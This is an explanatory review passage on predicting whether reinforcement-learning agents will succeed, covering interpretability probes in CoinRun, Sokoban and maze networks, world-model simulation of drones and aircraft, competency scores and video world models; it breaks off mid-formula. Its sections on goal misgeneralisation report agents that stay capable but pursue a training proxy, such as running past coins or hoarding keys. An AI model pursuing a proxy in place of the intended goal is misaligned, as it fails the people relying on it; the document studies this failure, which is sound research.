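The same tools helped explain individual mistakes. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw from view, and the agent, having no memory, jumped too far. At another point, the value estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step, mainly because the network misidentified the crouching character as a buzzsaw. A calibration check might show that such forecasts are inaccurate, but not why. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so we can't infer from them how common each kind of mistake is.

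Interpretable features might be a sign of competence. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged which of each network's main features were interpretable. With 100 training levels, the agents finished about 63% of new levels, and the judges found 20% of the features interpretable on average. With 100,000 levels, the figures were 99% and 84%. But the two measures didn't always rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on new levels rose to 74% while the share of interpretable features fell to 14%. The judging was subjective and not fully blind, and Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis that diverse training produces interpretable features "highly unproven".

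### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent has no explicit model for predicting the effects of its actions. The network solved more puzzles when given a few extra computation steps before moving. This improvement suggests planning, though a set of learned rules of thumb might also produce it.

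Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in a network of this type. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. They trained one set of probes to predict, from a square's activations, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, or "never" if it would not. A second set did the same for the agent's own steps onto the square. Both sets did far better than probes trained on the board alone. The predicted moves usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets, and the predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps.

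The causal test used puzzles designed with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. An edit added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the correct direction to the start of the long one. It counted as a success if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. In the last layer this worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's own path and 80.6% for the path of a box, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. In the first layer the rate for boxes was only 56.2%. The success rate of random vectors on the agent's path varied greatly between vectors, so an arbitrary disturbance can sometimes make the agent take the long route. The 200 puzzles of each kind were reflections and rotations of only 25 designs.

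A harder test came from Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, who used difficult standard puzzles and the smaller kind of edit. They scored their probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. (Plain accuracy would flatter the probes, because most squares never see a push and "never" is usually the right answer.)

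| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For boxes, the best case means trying all three alternative directions and counting a success if any of them works without obviously trapping the box. The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but editing the activations along the probe's direction changes the action as intended only about one time in 18. Judging by F1 scores alone would therefore overestimate its role in the agent's decisions.

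The weak result for the agent's direction was partly due to the probe. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory without probes, where a channel is a grid with one activation per square. They identified 59 that mark future paths. For example, a high activation in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Editing the channels for the agent's movement changed its action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, whereas erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the difference is not due only to the number of channels erased.

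The 2025 study also traced how a plan forms. Small blocks of weights extend a path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last steps, so another route can replace it. Researchers disagree about whether the network is searching. Bush and colleagues see signs that it evaluates plans and revises bad ones. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare several plans and pick the best.

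Knowing the mechanism helped the researchers extend the agent beyond the 10 × 10 boards used in training. If certain weights extend paths, strengthening them should help the network hold longer paths, and after the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 puzzle. In the 2024 study, they replaced the network's output stage, which only accepts the original board size, with a readout based on probes. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 puzzles (13%) that were larger in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 that fitted within the original size. On simple zigzag puzzles, it solved every size up to 15 × 15 and none larger. The researchers found this limit and the 13% success rate by testing the agent, rather than from their understanding of the network.

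A decoded plan forecasts an agent's behaviour, and the forecast can be accurate even when the behaviour is bad. For example, a probe's F1 score rises if it correctly predicts that the agent will push a box into a dead end. In Sokoban, one could turn the plan into a forecast of success by playing it out and checking whether every box reaches a target, because the rules are known and involve no chance. This forecast would be least reliable early on, when it would be most useful. The agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a puzzle, apparently to gain computing time. When it begins such a circle, the decoded box plan has an F1 score of about 51, compared with 68 at matching moments in other runs.

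The path channels also appeared in four more networks that differed only in their random initialization, and Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different architecture and a different game. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists the findings on emergent planning separately, including that the representations predict several steps ahead and that the agent revises its plan when its route is blocked. A network could show the first without the second, so a replication has to test each one.

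### Capable agents with the wrong goal

CoinRun is also a hard case for forecasting. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested with the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable under a distribution shift but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck instead.

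During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, and a high score cannot distinguish them. More tests on these levels would make the estimated success rate more precise, but they would not measure how often the policy succeeds when the coin is elsewhere.

To define goal misgeneralisation formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a recorded run τ. It was produced either by an agent pursuing one of many possible goals or by a "device", a rule that reacts to its surroundings without a goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but p_agent(τ) exceeds p_device(τ) on average. They calculated both in a simple grid world, where a lower value of −log p means a more probable run. For runs in which the policy headed efficiently to the goal's old location, the values were 14.1 for an agent and 30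 for a device, which clearly favours the agent hypothesis. For runs in which it wandered at random until it met a memorised route, they were 72 for an agent and 69 for a device, which favours the device hypothesis. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger tasks, so in CoinRun the diagnosis relies on observing the agent's behaviour.

An agent's behaviour can also help distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. In one game, the agent collects keys and gets a reward only for opening chests. Agents trained with few keys and many chests kept hoarding keys when chests were scarce. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by counting the keys an agent holds. Its test levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys is probably giving keys too much priority.

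Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent coped with coins anywhere after training on levels where they were spread over the rightmost 20%. But it is hard to predict which substitute goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although the reward did not favour colour over shape.

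### Redirecting a maze-solving agent

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these agents, which was trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

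In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting success. Straight-line distance mattered even after controlling for walking distance, so the agent seems more likely to go to cheese that is close on the screen, even when the walk is the same length. Because reaching the cheese is the task, the regression in effect forecasts success, and it does so without using the network's activations.

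Mini and colleagues then examined a layer of the network with 128 channels and identified by eye 11 whose activations follow the position of the cheese. To test these, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

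When the researchers set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. They measured their control by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target. On 13 × 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 for edits to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. These figures are per-step averages, not success rates. If each step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would walk straight to the target only 2.6% of the time, though it might also arrive after a few wrong turns.

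Moving the actual cheese steered the agent better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of locating it. Mini and colleagues also calculated how the activations differ when cheese is present. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to.

The behavioural pattern was mostly consistent across more than a dozen similar networks, but the 11 channels are from just one network. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* applies the same approach to a smaller network in a game with keys and a gem, and calls replication in other environments and architectures "the most critical target for future work".

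### Explaining the failure and foreseeing it

Mini and colleagues chose their network because it was already known to misgeneralise, so their analysis explained a known failure rather than predicting one. The work of Hilton and colleagues is a better test of whether such analysis can predict failure, because they examined their CoinRun agent before Langosco and colleagues reported the problem with moved coins. They found that the coin contributed positively to the value estimate, which might suggest that the agent seeks coins. But when Langosco's team later tested the same network on levels with moved coins, it ran past them like the other agents. The attribution may still have been right about the original levels. The coin was always at the end of those levels, so its contribution there could not show what the agent would do when the coin was somewhere else.

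A more targeted internal test might have revealed the problem. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. But to run this comparison in advance, someone would have had to think of separating the coin from the end of the level, and they could then just as easily have moved the coin and watched the agent.

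The value estimate is also misleading about where the agent will go. It is highest just to the left of the end wall, which suggests that the agent is trying to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. The value estimate and the action probabilities evidently came to depend on different substitutes for the coin, so an accurate account of one would be wrong about the other.

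In at least one case, reading the policy revealed a fault before tests confirmed it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained in a grid where the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The agent solved this task consistently, but its policy was a decision tree, and reading it showed that the agent had misgeneralised. The agent then got stuck in new environments where the goal and lava had moved. The forecast was successful, but it came from an intrinsic explanation rather than a post-hoc one. The environment was also a standard test for this fault, so the researchers knew what to look for.

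*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts an agent's preferences in unfamiliar situations from its training history, then measures how far those predictions are from the preferences the agent shows. This is a proper test of whether an agent's goals can be forecast. Whether the agent succeeds still depends on whether pursuing its preferred goal in deployment leads to the same outcome as pursuing the intended one.

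Suppose an engineer has established that a CoinRun agent moves right wherever the coin is. She can predict that it will miss many coins that lie off its usual route. To predict its success rate, she also needs to know how often it hits such coins by accident, which depends on the layout of the levels, and how many levels have the coin somewhere other than the end. For example, if the agent collects 99% of coins at the end and 40% of coins elsewhere, it succeeds 93% of the time when one level in ten has the coin elsewhere, and 46% of the time when nine in ten do.

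## Forecasting success from simulated outcomes

The most direct way to measure how often a policy succeeds is to run it many times and count the successes. For a delivery drone, this is slow, and every failure loses a parcel. An engineer can instead run the policy many times in a simulator, starting from the drone's current situation, and count how often the simulated drone arrives, provided the simulator models the drone's surroundings well enough.

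### From one observed state to a probability

Acharya and colleagues make such forecasts with the world model that they train on random actions. Their agent doesn't have a policy network. It plans each action afresh, an approach called model predictive control. For the drone, the algorithm would go like this:

1. Observe the drone's real state once, before take-off.
2. Generate many candidate sequences of actions over a short planning horizon. Use a planning model to predict where each one leads, score the results with the reward function, and keep only the first action of the best sequence.
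3. Give this action and the current state to the world model, and draw the next state at random from the distribution it produces.
4. Return to step 2 with the simulated state, and continue until the time for the task runs out.
5. Simulate the whole flight N times from the same starting state, and count how many flights meet the standard.

For an agent with a policy network, step 2 is a single pass through the network. The algorithm receives no further input from the real world after step 1, so forecasting a 60-step flight takes a chain of 60 predictions, each building on the previous ones.

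The world model must therefore get the probabilities right for whole runs, which it builds up as a product:

p(s₁, s₂, … | s₀; a₀, a₁, …) = p(s₁ | s₀; a₀) × p(s₂ | s₀, s₁; a₀, a₁) × …

Each factor depends on the entire history, not only the latest state. This matters when something hidden stays the same throughout a run, such as the weight of a parcel. A drone carrying an unusually heavy parcel climbs slowly for the whole flight, but a model without memory might make it slow at one step and quick at the next. These differences would average out, so too few of the simulated flights would be very late.

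Acharya and colleagues use a recurrent variational autoencoder (VAE). At each step, the network updates its memory and takes in a few random numbers, called latent variables. Different draws lead to different next states. During training, a second network, the encoder, infers latent variables from recorded states and actions. The training loss penalises errors in the predicted states, and it also penalises latent variables that stray too far from a fixed, simple distribution. After training, the researchers discard the encoder and draw the latent variables from that distribution.

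They compared this model with two others. The probabilistic network outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve for the next state but has no memory. The deterministic network has a memory but predicts a single next state, so all its simulated runs from a given start end the same way.

The tests used two simulated tasks, CartPole, which involves balancing a pole, and Pusher, in which a jointed arm has to push a ball to a target and leave it there at low speed. Some versions added noise to the actions, and one version of Pusher varied the arm's strength without giving the model this information. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) over 1,000 forecasts per task.

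| Task | Recurrent VAE | Probabilistic network | Deterministic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, average | 0.145 | 0.218 | 0.312 |
| CartPole without noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole with noise | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, average | 0.088 | 0.199 | 0.162 |
| Pusher without noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher with noise | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher with hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

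The recurrent VAE has the best score in every row. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, and both of the other models did worse than that on noisy CartPole. The deterministic network forecasts only 0 or 1, so its Brier score is the share of its forecasts that were wrong, in this case 48.5%.

It is harder to judge the VAE's skill from its own scores, because a constant forecast of 0.9 would score about as well on Pusher if the arm succeeded in 90% of the runs. The calibration curve for Pusher is better evidence. The VAE's forecasts covered the range of probabilities and followed the observed frequencies most closely, though not perfectly, while the probabilistic network's forecasts clustered near 0 and 1. A constant forecast could also be calibrated, but it would put only one point on the curve. The actual outcomes in these tests also came from a simulator, so the scores show how well a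 learned model can imitate a known simulator, not how well it would predict a physical robot.

An engineer can use one set of simulated runs to answer many questions, because the competency standard is applied only when the outcomes are counted. Acharya and colleagues simulated Pusher 100 times from a single starting state and estimated an 83% chance that the ball reaches the target within 15 seconds and a 4% chance that it exceeds 0.8 metres per second. If the customer changes the deadline, the engineer can recount the same runs. With only 100 runs, however, chance alone can move a figure like 83% by about seven points either way.

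### Noise and ignorance

A forecast can be uncertain because the world is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model hasn't learned enough (epistemic uncertainty). More data won't reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, gusts make a drone's path unpredictable even to someone who knows exactly how often they occur. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training data, data from the wrong conditions, or a badly designed model. If a model was trained only on flights in dry air, its forecasts will have epistemic uncertainty when it starts to snow, and training it on some flights in snow would reduce that uncertainty.

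The model described so far captures only aleatoric uncertainty, as its designers acknowledge. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, add the second kind by training several VAEs, known together as an ensemble. Where the models have had plenty of relevant data they should agree, and elsewhere they may not. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin:

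- total uncertainty = H(the average of the models' predictions)
- aleatoric uncertainty = the average of each model's own H
- epistemic uncertainty = the total minus the aleatoric part.

Suppose two models forecast whether the drone will clear a roof. If both give a probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50% and the total still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. A dispatcher who sees only "50%" can't tell these cases apart. In the first, she has to accept the risk or cancel the flight, whereas in the second, a few test flights could show which model is right.

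Acharya and colleagues tried this on Pusher, where the task was to get the ball to the target within 30 seconds. In the last row, the models started from states outside the range of their training data.

| Condition | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Noisy actions | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| Outside the training range | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

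The unfamiliar condition has the highest epistemic uncertainty, as it should, but its forecast of success is higher than the one for noisy actions. Someone who compared only the last column would therefore prefer the unfamiliar condition, even though the robot's model is least reliable there. The researchers call these results preliminary and don't compare the 84.3% with an actual success rate, so its accuracy is unknown.

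Under distribution shift, a success probability therefore needs an indication of how reliable the model is. An ensemble reveals unreliability only if its members disagree. If the drone has no wind gauge, every model receives the same inputs before take-off in a gale as in calm air. The models would all make the same confident forecast, so the measured epistemic uncertainty would stay low.

### Five factors

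Israelsen and colleagues place outcome forecasts in a wider framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, where "self-confidence" means a set of scores that the agent's software calculates for its own competency. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Factor | Question | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely outcomes good enough? | How many simulated flights arrive in time |
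| Solver quality | Is the method of choosing actions good enough for this task? | Whether a better planner would find a safer route |
| Model and data validity | Does the model match the real world? | Whether actual gusts resemble predicted ones |
| Alignment with user intent | Does the formal task capture what the user wants? | Whether the penalty for a lost parcel is high enough |
| Historical performance and experience | What do earlier tasks suggest? | How other drones fared on the same route |

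The paper gives calculations for the first two factors and mostly outlines possible approaches for the others. Checking the model against reality, for example, requires records of past tasks, which the drone doesn't have before its first flight in a new town. Alignment is even harder to assess because no established measure shows whether a formal description of a task leaves out something the user cares about.

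Their main example is a delivery vehicle that has to cross a road network without being caught by a pursuer. They calculate an optimal policy for each of three networks and simulate it 1,000 times. In the first network the vehicle can't avoid capture, in the second it has a few ways through, and in the third it has several escape routes. The outcome score rises from the first network to the third, although the policy is optimal in all three. An engineer therefore can't decide whether to send the vehicle just by checking that the policy's decisions are correct.

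Solver quality addresses the opposite problem, in which the task is feasible but the policy is poor. Israelsen and colleagues compare the distribution of total rewards from the agent's planner with that from a trusted, more thorough planner. In one test, the trusted planner looked eight moves ahead and the planners being assessed looked only one or three. To avoid running the trusted planner on every task, they train another model to predict how it would perform on a new one.

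The dependence between the factors is one-way. A low outcome score is no reason to doubt the simulator, but a high one means little if the simulator is wrong, so reporting the score alone hides the assumptions behind it.

### Condensing outcomes into a score

Israelsen and colleagues originally based the outcome score on total reward, so users had to understand the reward function before they could set a standard. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) uses generalized outcome assessment, which works with any outcome a user can rank, such as the number of targets visited or the battery charge left at the end.

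Each outcome gets a whole number z, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and the user picks the lowest acceptable one, z*. The simulated runs give the probability P(z) of each. Conlon and colleagues then calculate

score = (U − L)/(U + L),

where U is the sum of (z − z* + 1)P(z) over outcomes with z ≥ z*, and L is the sum of (z* − z)P(z) over outcomes with z ≤ z*. U measures how far the runs exceed the standard and L how far they fall short. The "+ 1" makes a run that only just meets the standard count in its favour. The score runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when none does.

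Suppose the probabilities of visiting 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 targets are 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.10, and the standard is 3. Then

U = 1 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.65

L = 3 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.30 = 0.65

and the score is 0, although the mission succeeds 55% of the time. The score weighs each run by its distance from the standard, so it isn't a probability. Very different chances of success can produce the same score:

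| Targets visited, with a standard of 3 | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 75% of runs, 0 in 25% | 75% | 0 |
| The mixture above | 55% | 0 |
| 4 in a third of runs, 2 in two thirds | 33% | 0 |

This weighting may suit someone who minds a complete failure more than a near miss, but it would mislead a user who only cares whether the drone visits three targets. The problem doesn't arise when the only outcomes are failure and success, because the score then reduces to 2p − 1, where p is the probability of success.

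The score also depends on how finely the user divides the outcomes. In a hypothetical example, half of all flights end with 45% of the battery left, half end with 20%, and the standard is 40%. The score is −0.54 if each percentage point is a separate outcome, −0.33 with bands of ten points, and 0 with only "enough" and "not enough". Under the proposed verbal labels, the same flights would be rated "very bad", "bad" and "fair" respectively.

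This makes the score hard to check against experience, because a score of 0 doesn't correspond to any particular frequency of success. An evaluator would have to use the probabilities from which the score was computed. Israelsen and colleagues also point to a method by Guyer and Dietterich that, without computing the score, estimates the probability that the total reward will fall within a range the user chooses, with a correction for calibration.

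### An aircraft in calm and windy weather

Conlon and colleagues applied the score to a simulated fixed-wing aircraft with a wingspan of 2.6 metres. The aircraft had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as possible. Its world model was a recurrent network trained on 40,000 one-minute flights with random actions, and a planner used that model to choose an action each second. The researchers sampled 25 simulated missions in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second.

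| Outcome | Calm: average (standard deviation) | Wind: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

The average times to reach the first target are nearly the same, but the spread is twice as large in wind. The wind sometimes carried the aircraft to a target early, but at other times the aircraft reached one only in the last few seconds. In wind, it visited between zero and four targets. For an operator who needs at least three targets, the calm forecast is labeled "very good", while the windy forecast amounts to an even chance.

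The labels can make success or failure sound more certain than it is, though. With a standard of 40% battery, the calm aircraft is rated "very good" and the windy one "very bad", which Conlon and colleagues take to mean near-certain success and near-certain failure. If the battery levels were normally distributed with the averages and spreads in the table, the scores would be about 0.59 and −0.59, which match the labels. Under the same assumption, however, about 70% of the calm flights and 29% of the windy ones would meet the standard.

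The sample is also small. If all 25 simulated missions succeed, the score is a perfect 1, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level.

The study's most important limitation is that it reports no separate missions for checking the forecasts. In its diagram of the method, the 25 missions come from a learned world model, but in its description of the experiment, they come from Gazebo, the robot simulator that also supplied the training data. If they came from Gazebo, they are a small sample of results from the test environment and don't show how well a learned model forecasts. In either case, the experiment shows that the score changes with wind in a sensible direction, but it doesn't test whether the forecasts are accurate.

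### Reassessment during a mission

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* proposes repeating the whole simulation during a flight only when an observation doesn't fit the earlier predictions. Repeating it every second would keep the forecast current, but would waste computing power whenever nothing had changed.

The test uses the surprise index, which is the sum of the probabilities of all observations less likely than the one that occurred. Suppose a robot's model gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 for seeing 0, 1, 2 and 3 craters at a certain point. If the robot sees one crater, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.03, which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.05, so the robot runs a new set of simulations from where it is. Even if the model is correct, the robot will see two or three craters in 10% of cases and set off a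 false alarm, but this only uses extra computing time.

The test used a simulated robot that delivered supplies to one of three places on a 50 × 50 grid. Craters could break the robot, and dust made its movements erratic. It either picked a destination at random, picked the one with the best initial forecast, or used forecasts and updated them after surprises. Each strategy made 100 attempts in each environment. When the obstacles stayed put, both forecasting strategies made more deliveries than random choice, and updating made no difference. When the obstacles moved at step 10 without the robot's knowledge, the strategy with updates made significantly more deliveries than either of the others.

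Here the forecasts were tested against separate outcomes, and they were good enough to choose between destinations, which requires ranking the destinations correctly but doesn't require calibrated probabilities. The conditions were also favourable, since the robot's model matched the environment exactly except for unknown obstacles, which its sensors could detect from ten squares away. A fault that produces no surprising observation until the crash wouldn't trigger any update.

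Sampling time is another obstacle for aircraft. On a laptop, sampling a set of missions took 46.7 seconds on average, and analysing them took 0.5 milliseconds. Unlike a ground robot, a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and wait for a new forecast, because it has to keep moving to stay up. A 60-second mission would be nearly over before the forecast was ready. Conlon and colleagues mention work on reusing earlier simulated runs, but warn that a change in conditions can make those runs invalid.

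### Robots in generated video

The systems described so far represent the world with a handful of numbers. Other world models generate video, so a robot's policy can act on what its camera would see. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, let policies act inside such a model and used a vision-language model to judge from the video whether each run succeeded. The generated videos reproduced the arm's movements well and preserved the policies' relative ranking. Realistic contact with objects remained difficult to generate, which is a serious weakness when the task is to pick something up. Many policies in this line of work learned from human demonstrations rather than rewards, but the method is the same for any policy that turns observations into actions.

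*GigaWorld-1* (2026) sets out what an evaluator of this kind should achieve. The success rates in the world model should agree with those in reality, and the main measure of agreement is the correlation between the two across policies. Several studies report high correlations:

| Study | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboScape* (2025) | Versions of one policy from different stages of training, on one lifting task, against a standard simulator | 0.953 |
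| *PlayWorld* (2026) | Varied policies, 20 real and 50 generated runs each | 0.877 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) | Six policies, 90 real sessions each | 0.983 |

Forecasts can correlate highly with real success rates and still be inaccurate. If three policies really succeed 10%, 30% and 50% of the time and the forecasts are 40%, 50% and 60%, the correlation is a perfect 1. These forecasts are safe to use for choosing the best policy, but a hospital that relied on the 60% forecast would overestimate how often that policy succeeds.

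Overly optimistic forecasts seem to be common. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that tasks were easier in both world models it tested than in reality, though it had only five real runs for each combination of task and policy. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model tended to show a robot completing the task even after a failed grasp. A line fitted to that model's results implies that it would forecast about 9% success for a policy that always fails. A model trained to follow the robot's actions more faithfully cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and almost eliminated the optimism. Both models' forecasts were compared with results from another simulator, not from real robots.

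One likely cause is a shortage of failures in the training data. *PlayWorld* reports that when a policy does something rare in the data, the baseline models drift towards familiar outcomes or produce unrealistic motion. Its model learned from robots playing on their own, an idea similar to Acharya and colleagues' use of random actions. The mix of policy failures the model predicted broadly matched the real one.

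Some of these results also aren't full forecasts. In *DreamTrue* and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model receives the policy's sequence of actions and predicts what follows. If those actions come from a completed run, they may already reveal the result, for example if the robot reaches for the same object twice. In a forecast made before the task, the policy has to respond to the simulated scene, so an early error in the scene changes every later action.

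Small technical choices in a world model can greatly affect how well it forecasts success. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three policies on 17 tasks inside five world models. These video models refine each prediction in several sampling steps, and using fewer steps reduces computation. With only two steps, the models trained purely to reconstruct images ranked the policies Octo and OpenVLA in the wrong order, while models that also learned how scenes change over time ranked them correctly. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), adding supervision on the physical state raised the average correlation with real success rates from 0.60 to 0.89. Judging the models by how convincing their videos look would miss both improvements.

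A planner can make a world model's errors worse by steering the drone towards places where the model is too optimistic. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the drone can fit between two chimneys. A planner that searches the same model for the quickest route will choose that gap, and the forecast will show the parcel arriving early. Using a separate model for planning, as Acharya and colleagues do, should help, but only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. The surest way to find out whether it helps is to score the forecasts against records of real flights.

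### Rare failures and their causes

Halving the sampling error of a forecast takes four times as many simulated runs, and ruling out rare failures takes especially many. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1%, an engineer needs 299 runs without a failure. At the speed of the aircraft study, just under two seconds per mission, this takes over nine minutes for each combination of starting state and weather. That is practical the night before a delivery, and more computers would shorten it. However, these runs can only rule out failures that the simulator can produce.

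You also can't tell from a success rate why the failures happen. Israelsen and colleagues show this with the third road network, which has several escape routes. When they stopped calculating the policy too early, the outcome score fell to −1, the same as for a hopeless task. The score was correct, but a supervisor who saw only that number might have concluded that the roads were impassable, when the remedy was to let the calculation finish. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting solver quality alongside the outcome score.

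Simulation can also help find the cause of failures, because an engineer can change one thing at a time. Suppose the drone crashes in 100 of 1,000 simulated flights. If she turns off the wind and the crashes fall to 10, the wind contributes to most of them. If she keeps the wind but doubles the planner's computing time, and the crashes again fall to 10, the drone could have coped with the gusts by planning better. These experiments identify conditions that matter, but they don't show how the policy uses its inputs. To study that before the drone makes real deliveries, she can apply post-hoc methods such as saliency maps or surrogate trees to the traces of the simulated crashes. But if the simulator exaggerates the gusts between the buildings, she may accurately explain crashes that would never happen in real flights.

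## Internal signals as indicators of success

A simulated forecast needs a good simulator and, for the small aircraft, most of a minute of computing. The policy's own networks produce numbers such as action probabilities and value estimates at every step, with almost no extra computation. Engineers can log these numbers to explain what an agent is doing and try to predict from them whether it will succeed, but a number that describes behaviour well may still predict success poorly.

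### Seven measures of interestingness

IxDRL, the toolkit by Sequeira and Gervasio, calculates seven measures, each from −1 to 1, at every step of an agent's traces. The two researchers call these measures dimensions of interestingness because an unusual value might prompt a person to investigate.

| Measure | What it should capture | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Value | How good the agent's prospects are | The value estimate V, rescaled |
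| Confidence | How strongly the policy prefers some actions to others | The entropy of the action probabilities |
| Goal conduciveness | How fast the prospects are improving | The slope of V over the last few steps |
| Incongruity | A mismatch between predicted and actual rewards | The error in V from one step to the next |
| Riskiness | How much the choice of action matters | The gap between the best and worst Q-values, or between the two highest action probabilities |
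| Stochasticity | How random the environment is | The spread of the predicted returns |
| Familiarity | How much experience the agent has of such situations | The agreement between several learned models of the environment |

For a choice between n actions, confidence is

C = 1 − 2J, where J = −(1/log n) Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s).

J is the entropy of the action probabilities divided by its maximum possible value. If the drone is equally likely to choose the gap or the detour, J is 1 and its confidence is −1. If it chooses the gap with 90% probability, its confidence is only 0.06, rising to 0.84 at 99% and 1 at 100%. For continuous actions, such as thrust, the toolkit uses a different measure of spread.

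Goal conduciveness is

G = sin(arctan(100 × dV/dt)),

where V is rescaled so that the lowest estimate in all the recorded traces is 0 and the highest is 1. The sine and arctangent simply squeeze the slope into the range from −1 to 1. A rise of 0.001 per step gives 0.10, a rise of 0.01 gives 0.71, and a rise of 0.05 gives 0.98. Because of the rescaling, even an agent that fails every time reaches a value of 1 somewhere in its traces, so neither this measure nor the rescaled value is a probability of success.

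Incongruity compares the value estimate for the previous state, s, with what followed:

I = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

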